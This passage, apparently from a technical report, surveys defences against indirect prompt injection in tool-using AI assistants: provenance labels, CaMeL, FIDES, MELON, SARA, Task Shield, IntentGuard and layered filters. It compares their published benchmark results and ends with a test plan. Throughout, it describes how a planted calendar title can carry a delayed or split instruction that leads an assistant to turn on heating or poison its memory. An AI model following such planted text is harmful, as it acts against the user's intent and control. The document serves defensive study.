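where ⊔, the "join", gives U if at least one input is U, and T otherwise. A model's output counts every message in the context as an input, because software can't reliably tell which messages affected it. Once a context is untrusted, adding trusted text can't make it trusted again.

A sensitive action may run only if

ℓ(tool) ⊔ ℓ(argument₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argumentₙ) = T

so both the choice of tool and every detail of the call must come from trusted text.

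Labels can also record who may read a piece of data. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, the assistant may send a summary of both only to Ben. This restriction limits what an injection can leak, but it doesn't prevent the injection itself.

Costa and colleagues define these rules for a single task, which ends when the assistant answers the user. To cover delayed instructions, the software has to keep the context's label when it carries the context into the next turn. If it resets the label whenever the user writes, it has the same weakness as the same-turn block.

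### The three turns with labels

The table repeats the exchange that got past the reply check, in which the user says "yes" without taking in a question about the heating.

| Turn | New text and its label | Context afterwards | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks what is on tomorrow. | The question: T. The stranger's event title: U. The assistant's list: U. | U | None |
| 2. The user asks where the first meeting is. | The question: T. The assistant's answer, with its own question about the heating: U. | U | None |
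| 3. The user says "yes". | The "yes": T. | U | Turn on the heating: U, so the software stops it |

The software stops the action in turn 3, after the model proposes it but before it runs. The user's "yes" is genuine and trusted, but the model wrote the proposal after reading a context that also contained the stranger's title. With a plain delayed instruction, the assistant would propose the heating action in turn 2, and the software would stop it there. In both cases, the software doesn't have to interpret the conversation or guess what the user heard.

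A defence that tracks labels can ask the user instead of refusing a call outright. *PACE* (2026) notes that RTBAS, an earlier label-based defence, does this when its automatic screening can't establish that a call is safe. An approval card bound to the exact call would suit this well, and the label would let the card show that the heating time comes from an event an outside sender added, which it couldn't do before. But the order of the steps matters. *CONTINUITY* (2026) warns that software can bind an approval to an exact action after another component has already discarded the provenance.

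### How labels spread

Suppose that after hearing tomorrow's events the user says, "Turn the heating on at six." The reply check allows this, but the label rule blocks it because the model that turns the user's trusted sentence into a tool call has also read the calendar. After one question about tomorrow, the assistant can't control the heating for the rest of the conversation. Security researchers call this label creep. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which gives a mathematical account of labelled agents, an ordinary tool-calling agent can't usefully apply a label check to sending email, because the check would always fail.

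More precise tracking would help if it were reliable. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) proposes NeuroTaint, a tracker meant to detect whether untrusted data actually influenced an action. In 140 test scenarios where untrusted data had no influence, NeuroTaint raised one false alarm, while Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, raised 94. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases in which data affected the agent's path through a task, compared with three for NeuroTaint. But NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 scenarios designed to confuse it with several sources on overlapping topics, while FIDES was wrong in nine. NeuroTaint's developers ran these tests, so the results may understate FIDES's performance.

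*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. A designer would then need to set a threshold, and even a low one could let an attack through, because a decision such as whether to turn on the heating is only one bit of information.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A more dependable way to limit label creep is to stop untrusted text from reaching the model that chooses actions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base six patterns on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so the patterns restrict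 what an agent can do. The table applies them to the calendar and heating assistant.

| Pattern | How it works | What a planted event could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Nothing to the choice of action, but the assistant can't time the heating by the calendar |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside data. | Change a detail of a planned call, such as the time |
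| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each event and returns a restricted answer, which the software combines with the others. | Falsify the answer about that event |
| Dual LLM | A planner with tools handles placeholders, and a model without tools reads the text behind them. | Falsify the value behind a placeholder |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls the tools and the model without tools. | Falsify data that passes through the program |
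| Context minimisation | The software deletes text that later steps don't need. | Influence whatever happens before the deletion |

In the paper's calendar example, a user asks for today's schedule to be sent to their boss. The plan already contains the calendar lookup and the message to the boss, so a planted event can't change the recipient or add another email, though it can change the text of the message.

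Beurer-Kellner and colleagues designed context minimisation for hostile text in the user's own message, perhaps pasted from a website. Calendar software could do something similar by passing a user's request, such as "Turn the heating on at six", to a fresh context that has never held an event title. The resulting call is trusted, and the label rule allows it. A bare "yes" would mean nothing in the fresh context, which is inconvenient but safe. "An hour before the second meeting" would also mean nothing there unless the software fetched the time separately.

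In a long conversation, a plan fixed in advance offers this protection only if the planner's history is also free of untrusted text. By the second turn, an ordinary history contains the assistant's list of events, so the software would have to replace that list with a placeholder before passing the history to the planner, while still showing the user the real list.

### CaMeL: a program fixed in advance

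CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a version of the code-then-execute pattern that Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no tool results. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For "Turn the heating on an hour before my first meeting", the program might look like this:

```
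events = calendar.read("tomorrow")
start = isolated_model("When does the first event start?", events)
heating.on(at = one_hour_before(start))
```

A special interpreter then runs the program. The isolated model reads the events but has no tools, so an instruction in an event title can affect only the value of `start`. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that adds checks in temporal logic, explains that the interpreter records where every value came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these records before each tool call. A policy could therefore refuse a start time taken from an outsider's event, such as the false early meeting.

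Untrusted data can still affect which of the planner's already written steps run. If the program turns on the heating only when the first meeting is before eight, a stranger who adds an early meeting can trigger that step, but can't add a new step that opens a window.

The planner has to write its program without seeing the data. This makes some tasks awkward, because the planner needs the format of each tool's results in advance, and others impossible, such as "do whatever Ana's email asks". *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL's version of Python also excludes user-defined and recursive functions. The paper proposes using another programming language's standard compiler to check a program's permissions before it runs, instead of tracking data while it runs.

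Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that an assistant with an orchestrator can be vulnerable even when each agent has its own CaMeL protection. The orchestrator's program could insert a tool result into a message to another agent. The receiving agent treated that message as its user's request, so its planner read a stranger's text as trusted. In the heating example, a calendar title could lose its untrusted label on the way from the orchestrator to the home agent.

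One remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. The data values keep their provenance when they move between agents, and the receiving planner never sees them.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each environment's tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past CaMeL on each agent used the gap between agents. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues don't take this as proof of general resistance.

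On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for an orchestrator and four specialised agents, separate CaMeL protection lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The additional loss with Multi-CaMeL was 3.2 points on average and less than one point for those two models. The loss from using a fixed program seems to shrink as models get better at writing one, but it remains substantial.

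### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner work step by step instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. It shows the planner the trusted fields but moves each untrusted field into a variable and shows only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted.

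The planner can then pass the variable unopened to another tool, query an isolated model about it, or open it. Opening it makes the context untrusted and may rule out later actions. The isolated model's answer also goes into a variable, but the planner can require it to be of a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a list.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The planner has the isolated model check for such an email and reads its yes-or-no answer. If the answer is "yes", the planner has the isolated model extract the meeting details into another variable, then passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. A stranger who sent one of the emails has influenced only one bit of the planner's context. A policy may allow this because one bit can hardly contain an instruction.

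FIDES therefore includes the type in the label, so that a policy can treat an untrusted yes-or-no answer more leniently than an untrusted sentence. Choosing one of 24 hours for the heating conveys at most about 4.6 bits. The hour can still be wrong, so typed values protect the choice of action much better than its details.

The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks an assistant running GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it. The middle column gives the results for an ordinary assistant whose software tracks labels and blocks untrusted actions.

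| Environment | No tracking | Tracking and blocking | FIDES with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| **Average** | **84.3%** | **41.9%** | **50.0%** |

Label creep roughly halves the number of completed tasks, and hiding data in variables recovers only part of the loss. Travel is an exception because the policies let many of its tools run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES's average advantage over the ordinary assistant with blocking grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

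In the attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary assistant and none succeeded with the policies on, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that they judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly or that the policies permitted. The zero is partly due to how they labeled the data, because they marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labeled as trusted. A real designer has to guess which fields a stranger can write to. Costa and colleagues also left fixed answer types out of the version they tested, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

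### Separating agents

Giving the calendar its own agent keeps the calendar's label out of the other agents' contexts until the agents exchange information. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how much this helps. The simulation used no language models. It generated random tasks of 20 dependent tool calls, let some calls introduce a restrictive label, and measured the share of calls that carried it.

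Labels spread least when agents could pass data directly to the agents that needed it. With five agents and four labelled calls per task, sending everything through a central orchestrator raised the share of calls under the label by about five percentage points. The orchestrator picks up the labels of everything that passes through it, as in the heating example. Adding agents reduced the spread, and so did giving the labelled calls to only a few of them. No arrangement prevented the spread, because some tasks need the labelled data. For those tasks, the designer needs a safe way to relax a label, such as a typed value or the user's approval.

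### Running the assistant twice

Software can check for untrusted influence without tracking labels by doing a comparison run. It runs the assistant a second time with part of the input removed and checks whether the proposed action changes. It can remove the external data to see whether the user's request alone leads to the action, or remove the user's request to see whether the external data alone does.

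*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the version that removes the user's request. At each step, a second run receives all the tool results so far, but with a neutral task, such as summarising them, in place of the user's. An ordinary calendar gives this run no reason to call a tool, but a planted instruction might. The software stores every call the second run proposes and stops the assistant if a call in the real run is similar enough to one of them.

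On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. Without an attack, the share of completed tasks fell from 80.41% to 68.04%. MELON raised nine false alarms in 97 harmless tasks, all when the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues regard those alarms as justified, but the user would see a refusal. MELON also doubles the number of model calls. The researchers examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the attacker achieved the goal through the assistant's text, which MELON doesn't compare.

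The real run may finish the user's task before it acts on an injection, while the second run acts on it immediately. MELON therefore stores the second run's calls and compares them with the real run's later calls. Without these stored calls, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 1.75%.

The store may not help when an instruction waits for the user to say something. Neither run proposes the action when the assistant reads the calendar. After the user replies, only the real run proposes it, because the software has removed the reply from the second run. The second run has no matching call, so MELON would treat the action as the user's own. Zhu and colleagues didn't test delays across turns, so this is an inference from the design.

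Removing the external data instead has a different weakness. Suppose the software deletes the calendar from the second run but leaves the assistant's question about the heating. The user's "yes" still makes sense, so both runs propose the heating action, and the calendar appears to have had no influence. Provenance labels can correct this by marking the question as derived from the calendar, so that the software removes it too and the second run no longer proposes the action. But the same thing would happen if the assistant had made a helpful suggestion based on a real meeting, so the comparison can show that the calendar influenced an action, but not whether the user allowed it.

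### Separating influence from authority

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (August 2026) bases a defence called SARA on that distinction. Outside data may influence an action, and often has to, but it can't authorise one. If the user wants the heating to suit the first meeting, the assistant has to get the time from the calendar. An event title containing an instruction to turn on the heating is different, because the user may never have requested that action.

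SARA keeps three records. The first is a contract, drawn up from the user's request, that lists the permitted effects and their scope. The second lists every action that a tool result has proposed. A separate model fills it by reading each result without seeing the user's request. The third is a log of calls that SARA allowed and that ran successfully.

Once a proposed action has appeared in any tool result, each later call with real effects must fall within the contract, follow from successful earlier steps, and use only arguments that the user or those steps support. A value that first appeared in a stranger's proposal doesn't gain support by appearing again later in the log. Otherwise, an attacker's address could become acceptable just because the assistant had looked it up.

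The table compares defences on an assistant running GPT-4o-mini. AgentDyn is a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent discovers while doing them.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo: attack success rate | AgentDyn: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDyn: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.46% | 15.79% | 65.01% | 16.07% |
| CaMeL | 40.94% | 0.11% | 25.30% | 0.12% |
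| MELON | 63.77% | 0.85% | 48.94% | 0.69% |
| SARA | 66.67% | 0.06% | 56.03% | 0.17% |

SARA keeps far more of the assistant's usefulness than CaMeL at a similar level of security, although SARA's developers ran the comparison and didn't adapt the attacks to each defence. CaMeL completed 71.74% of AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the weak model accounts for part of its poor result here. SARA relies on language models to interpret requests and tool results, so it offers no formal guarantee. It also roughly doubles the text that the models have to process.

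Without a record of earlier proposals, the attack success rate against SARA rose from 0.06% to 3.37% on AgentDojo and from 0.17% to 3.02% on AgentDyn. But SARA clears its records when the task for one user request ends, so in the three-turn example, the proposal it recorded in turn 1 would be gone by turn 3.

A designer could keep the records for the whole conversation, but would then have to decide what a bare "yes" authorises. The "yes" can count as consent if the assistant's question is labelled trusted. If it is labelled untrusted, the software should ask the user to approve the exact action.

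### Rules for memory

For labels to survive into later sessions, the software needs rules for writing, storing and retrieving entries in the assistant's memory:

1. The software records each entry's source and label in a separate field that the model can't edit.
2. A new entry *m* gets the label of the whole context *C* in which the model wrote it, so ℓ(*m*) = ℓ(*C*). After reading an outsider's invitation, the assistant can save only untrusted entries.
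3. Summarising, merging or copying entries keeps the most restrictive label among them.
4. When a later session retrieves an entry, the entry's label joins that session's context.
5. An entry becomes trusted only if the user approves its exact text.

Suppose a planted invitation title leads the assistant to save, on Monday, that the user likes the heating on at five. On Thursday a new session starts with a trusted context, and the user asks for a warm house the next morning. Retrieving the saved preference makes the context untrusted, so the software blocks the heating command or asks the user. The card can show that the preference was saved on Monday, in a session where the assistant had read an outside invitation.

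*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) uses several levels of trust instead of two. An entry from an external source may support an action that only reads data. Navigation requires an entry from the user's own history, while purchases, the use of credentials and other actions with side effects require one that the user has confirmed. A fixed program checks each argument against the entry that supplied it, so an unrelated confirmed memory can't justify using an address supplied by a stranger. The program determines an entry's origin only from the software's records and ignores any claims about origin in the entry's text.

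*PerMIT* (2026) is stricter and hides untrusted entries from the main model. If the model tries to read one, it gets the same empty reference it would get for an entry that doesn't exist. The software can show the entry to the user and, if the user accepts it, copy the displayed text into a new trusted entry, leaving the untrusted original unchanged. Text that the user pastes into the chat also starts as untrusted, since people often paste a stranger's words. The model can still read notes it writes itself, but those notes alone can't authorize a sensitive action.

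Hiding untrusted entries avoids label creep because the model never reads them, but the assistant can't use even a harmless note until the user confirms it. Letting the model read untrusted entries is more convenient but restricts later actions more often. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in retrieval, where ranking doubtful sources lower can improve accuracy but can also exclude legitimate evidence.

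The software also has to protect the labels. In *MemLineage* (2026), the program that runs the agent holds separate cryptographic keys for the user, the agent and any tool allowed to write to memory. It signs each entry with the writer's key, so a tool can't pass off its own entry as the user's. But a signature shows only who wrote an entry. If the agent writes a note after reading a stranger's invitation, the agent's signature is valid even though the stranger influenced the note, so the entry also needs a record of its chain of sources.

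Under both *PerMIT* and the scheme with several trust levels, a user's confirmation can turn a stranger's text into a trusted memory. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives little reason to expect users to decide carefully at that point. A mistaken confirmation is worse than approving one bad action, because later sessions will treat the memory as the user's own wish. A confirmed memory should therefore keep a record of its original source, expire after a set time, and never replace approval for actions as serious as opening a window.

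## Combining filters, trained resistance and task checks

Unlike provenance labels, many of the defences in commercial assistants depend on judging what a piece of text means. Developers try to detect injected instructions, train the model to ignore them, or compare the assistant's behaviour with the user's request. Each method makes mistakes, so developers combine several in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

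### One invitation passing through Google's layers

In its June 2025 post on layered defence, Google describes a specially trained model and five further layers in Gemini. Suppose an assistant that manages a user's calendar and heating had the same layers, and a stranger's invitation added an event whose title contained a delayed instruction about the heating. The user asks about tomorrow's events, and the assistant reads the title.

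Google trained Gemini to resist such text long before the invitation arrived. Google DeepMind describes the training in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a post introducing the white paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). An automated system attacked Gemini with injections meant to extract sensitive information, and researchers then trained Gemini on these attacks to ignore the injection and carry out the user's original request. Google DeepMind says this lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal tasks, but the post gives no figures.

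Trained resistance is part of the model, so it can work in any turn. But the model can list tomorrow's events correctly in the first turn and still follow an instruction in an event's title in the second, when the user's request has changed and the title is part of the conversation history. The post doesn't mention training on examples of this kind.

Content classifiers check the emails and files that Gemini retrieves. Gemini then blocks the whole response, leaves out the suspicious items or continues normally. A delayed instruction is already complete when Gemini retrieves it, so a classifier may well detect it as easily as an immediate one. If it does, the instruction never enters the context and the delay doesn't help the attacker. If it doesn't, the instruction stays in the conversation, and Google doesn't say whether the classifiers check the history again. An instruction split into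 parts is harder to detect because each part may look harmless.

Google also surrounds the content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore hostile instructions, a method it calls security thought reinforcement. A reminder should help when the user's next message is "Where is the first meeting?", because the heating clearly isn't part of that task. It helps much less when the user says "yes", because the assistant's own question then defines the task. Repeating the reminder in every turn is easy, but it won't resolve this ambiguity.

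The next layer cleans links and formatting in the assistant's response. Loading an image from an outside address can send private data to whoever runs that address, so Gemini doesn't display external images. It also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service considers suspicious. The layer works equally well against immediate and delayed instructions because it acts on the model's response, but it doesn't stop tool calls, such as one that turns on the heating.

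User confirmation comes just before a risky action, so a delayed instruction has to get past it in whichever turn it takes effect. An approval card protects better against such instructions than a "yes" in the chat.

Gemini displays a notice when its defences find something suspicious. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* explains that Gemini may then use only some of the content, or none of it. A notice in the first turn would warn the user before a delayed instruction could take effect. But if every layer missed the instruction, the user would see no notice and might take that as a sign of safety. Blocking could also let one crude injection in an inbox prevent the user from getting a summary of the other messages.

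### Updating the layers

In its April 2026 post, Google explains how it keeps these defences current. It collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack systems, outside researchers and public reports. Its staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates and record the technique and likely impact in a central catalogue. A system called Simula then generates variants, which Google says has increased its production of synthetic data by 75%.

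Engineers use some of the variants to retrain the classifiers and keep others for testing. They also revise the instructions given to language models that act as defences. For urgent threats, they can block a text pattern or change a central set of rules for tool calls, links and tool chaining (using one tool after another). A chaining rule could stop the heating from running after a calendar lookup, but it would catch a delayed instruction only if it still applied in later turns, and Google doesn't say whether its rules do.

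Google measures an update by running simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with the changed defence on and then off. This is a good method because it measures what one layer adds to the others. But Google publishes no success rates from these tests, and testing with variants of catalogued attacks may not show much about how the defences would handle a new technique.

### Checking whether an action serves the user's task

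A classifier has to recognise hostile text. Another option is to ignore whether the text looks hostile and ask whether the proposed action helps the user. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built a check that does this in four steps:

1. A language model extracts every instruction from each new message, including instructions that are only implied.
2. If the user wrote the message, the software adds its instructions to a list of the user's goals, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ.
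3. If the message came from the assistant or a tool, the model scores how much each instruction *e* contributes to each goal, from 0 to 1.
4. The software adds up the scores. If the total is zero, it warns the assistant and blocks any tool call involved.

The total for one instruction is

*C*(*e*) = *c*(*e*, *t*₁) + … + *c*(*e*, *t*ₙ)

where *c* is the score against a single goal. Looking up a room's availability would score well for a user who wants to book that room, even though the lookup doesn't book anything.

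In the running example, turning on the heating doesn't help list tomorrow's events or find the first meeting, so Task Shield should block a plain delayed instruction in the second turn. It also checks the assistant's text, so it could stop the assistant from asking the misleading question about the heating. The reply check has no equivalent step. Jia and colleagues' examples of misaligned messages include an assistant responding to a request for a summary by proposing to post it on social media. However, Task Shield may also suppress useful suggestions, such as a reminder for an early meeting.

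If the question gets through, the user's "yes" may count as a new goal, and turning on the heating would then score highly. The algorithm also adds goals but never removes them, so in a long conversation, a heating request from Monday could still justify an injected heating command on Tuesday. Each added goal gives an irrelevant action another chance to score above zero by mistake. If that happened independently in 2% of comparisons, an irrelevant action would pass 2% of the time with one goal and 33% of the time with 20.

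Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield against three fixed attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest attack succeeded against an assistant running GPT-4o in 47.69% of cases without a defence and in 2.07% with Task Shield. With no attack, the assistant completed 69.07% of tasks without Task Shield and 73.20% with it. Each task ran only once, so this small gain may be noise. The researchers acknowledge that adaptive attacks might work better, since Task Shield uses language models for both extraction and scoring.

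### Asking which instructions the model is following

Text that looks like an instruction does no harm if the model ignores it. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents IntentGuard, a defence that tries to identify which instructions the model intends to follow. It works with models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

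IntentGuard inserts text at the start of the model's reasoning to get it to list the instructions it will follow. Just before the model finishes reasoning, IntentGuard has it revise the list. The prompt includes an example of a model adding a malicious instruction during this revision, which encourages the model to declare late changes of mind.

The software then compares each listed instruction with short stretches of the input to find where the instruction came from. If its words match a tool result closely enough, the software either asks the user for confirmation or hides the matching text and runs the model again.

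The researchers tested IntentGuard on AgentDojo and on Mind2Web, a benchmark for agents that use websites. They ran two open-weight models against fixed attacks and three kinds of attack optimised against each defence. In the strongest attack, another language model repeatedly rewrote the injection. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-32B, this attack succeeded in 72.3% of cases without a defence and in 9.2% with IntentGuard. On Mind2Web, the rates were 100% and 8.5%. IntentGuard raised no false alarms in the harmless cases, and task completion fell in only one of the four combinations of model and benchmark, from 84% to 81%.

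The weak point is that the model's list of the instructions it intends to follow can be incomplete. On AgentDojo under the strongest attack, the model carried out 30.2% of all instructions, counting both the user's own and the injected ones. More than a third of those it carried out (10.9% of all instructions) were missing from its list.

The method seems fairly well suited to plain delay. In the first turn, the model may leave the event title off its list because it doesn't yet intend to act on it. But it should list the instruction when it begins to follow it, and the software can then trace the wording to the calendar if the source labels have been kept. An exchange that ends with the user's "yes" is harder to handle, because the closest match to the listed instruction may be the assistant's own question. IntentGuard's basic scheme labels only system text, user messages and outside data,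 so the designer would have to label the assistant's earlier messages too.

### Passing on only the data that the task needs

An assistant looking for someone's email address may receive a whole contact record, including a free-text comment written by a stranger. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), the software passes on only the address.

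Before the tool runs, a language model specifies what data the tool should return, in what format, and which values would make sense. For example, a date might have to follow a set pattern, and an age might have to fall between 0 and 120. The model then extracts only the matching data from the tool's result.

This doesn't work when the user wants an email summarised, because the assistant needs the whole text. For such cases, Yu and colleagues added a second module that gives the tool result to a model and checks whether the model proposes a tool call. If it does, the software rejects the result or has the model remove the words that prompted the call.

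Text that the first module removes can't influence any later turn. The second module treats text as safe if it causes no immediate tool call, and a delayed instruction is meant to cause none. In the calendar example, the software can discard the planted title if the user wants only the time of the first meeting, but not if the user wants a list of events, because the titles are then part of the answer. Neither module would catch a false early meeting, because its time is plausible and has the right format. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for altered details such as a payment address.

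The table shows selected results for all three methods. The researchers used different attacks and models, so the rows don't rank the defences.

| Defence | Model on AgentDojo | Attack success rate, without and with the defence | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with the defence | Did the attacks adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | GPT-4o | 47.69%, 2.07% | 69.07%, 73.20% | No |
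| IntentGuard | Qwen3-32B | 72.3%, 9.2% | 77.3%, 77.3% | Yes |
| Parsing, then checking for tool calls | Qwen3-32B | 29.82%, 0.11% | 83.51%, 45.36% | No |

Tool-result parsing nearly eliminated the fixed attack but reduced the number of tasks the assistant completed by almost half. For Qwen3-32B, parsing alone was a better compromise when the parser had the full conversation as input. The assistant completed 72.16% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 0.69% of cases on average. That average includes a condition with no attack, counted as zero, so the rate across the three real attacks was about 0.9%.

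None of the three research teams reports testing an instruction triggered by a later user message, so the behaviour expected in the running example is inferred from how the defences work.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an assistant has three layers that each miss 10% of hostile messages. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

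But a message that deceives one layer may be unusually likely to deceive the others. Suppose that messages which pass the first layer then pass each of the others half the time. The result is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

The table follows 10,000 hostile messages in both cases.

| Messages remaining | Independent failures | Related failures |
|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
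| After the second layer | 100 | 500 |
| After the third layer | 10 | 250 |

Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal this 25-fold difference, because the second layer could miss 1,000 of the 10,000 messages in both cases. If the failures are related, 500 of those 1,000 messages would also have passed the first layer. The designer has to run the layers together to find out how many messages get past both.

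Layers are likely to fail together if their developers trained them on the same known attacks or if they rely on similar language models. A delayed instruction in an event title might also get past several layers at once, such as a classifier trained mostly on immediate instructions, a model trained on the same examples and a test for immediate tool calls. A provenance label depends on where the title came from, not its wording, so it should fail for different reasons. Combining a classifier with a provenance label is probably more useful than adding a second classifier.

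False refusals also add up. If three layers each independently block 2% of legitimate actions, the assistant refuses 5.9% of them.

Anthropic has published measurements of the effect of adding extra layers of defense to older Claude models that use a web browser. The tests used an automated attacker that adapted its injections and had 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | Attack success rate, model alone | With earlier safeguards | With improved safeguards |
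|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The earlier safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, but the improved ones cut its attack success rate by more than four fifths. Adding layers can work, but the number of layers is a poor predictor of how well they work.

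### Repeated and adaptive attacks

An attacker who can keep trying does far better than the success rate for a single attempt suggests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some targets evidently resist repeated attempts.

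Safeguards may also help less against an attacker who keeps trying. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed even without safeguards, so the rate in one setting can be very different from the rate in another.

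Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted attacks to 12 published defences, including MELON and PIGuard, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The near-zero attack success rates that most of the developers had reported are therefore weak evidence of protection. Google DeepMind similarly found that some defences that had worked well on Gemini against fixed attacks were much less effective against adapted ones. The low rates for Task Shield and tool-result parsing come from fixed attacks and deserve the same caution. IntentGuard's result is stronger evidence, although its designers also designed the attacks.

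This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that enough filters will make an assistant secure, but it is a weaker objection to layers meant to make attacks take more effort. Google DeepMind accepts that no model is completely immune and says its goal is to make attacks harder and costlier. At the rates used above, and if messages are independent, an attacker would need an average of 10 messages for one success against a single layer, 40 against three layers with related failures, and 1,000 against three with independent failures. Each failed message also gives the developer a chance to notice the attack and update the defences. Nasr and colleagues don't think adding filters solves the underlying problem, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

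Making attacks take more effort helps only so much, because an attacker may be able to rehearse on a personal account with the same assistant and send the victim only the message that worked. Layers that restrict damage are more dependable. If the assistant can't display outside images, or open a window without on-screen approval, those restrictions still apply when the attacker has found wording that passes every filter. CaMeL's fixed program also restricts what a successful injection can do. A sensible design uses filters to reduce the number of attacks that reach the model and firm limits to contain the ones that succeed.

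### Figures for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted prompt injection better than Claude Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

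These rates are very low by earlier standards, but they don't show the problem is solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. Anthropic also chose the browser scenarios for its own model. Neither figure is specific to delayed instructions, so a developer building a calendar assistant on Opus 5 can't assume the same rates apply when a planted event title stays in the conversation for several turns.

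## Testing a check against delay and splitting

Published attack rates seldom separate immediate instructions from delayed ones, so a developer who relies on a check has to test it directly against delay and splitting. A good test varies the length of the delay, whether the attacker splits the planted instruction, and what the user says just before the assistant proposes the action.

### The test matrix

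| What varies | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Delay | Same turn; next turn; many turns later, such as ten; new session |
| Splitting | One item and one action; parts in separate items; effect spread over several actions |
| User's reply | An unrelated request; a vague acknowledgement, such as "okay"; a plain "yes" |

Combining these gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 conditions, or 3,600 runs at 100 per condition. The reply is the last thing the user says before the assistant proposes the action. In the same-turn conditions, it is the message that leads the assistant to read the planted item, such as "yes" after "Shall I read out tomorrow's events?"

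The injected instruction should ask for a harmless marker action, such as writing a line to a test log. The tester classes this action as sensitive so that the check treats it like turning on the heating. To test splitting, each call can add a small amount to a counter, and the attack succeeds if the total passes, without approval, a limit above which approval is required. The test account should contain only invented people and events and have no access to real contacts, devices or websites.

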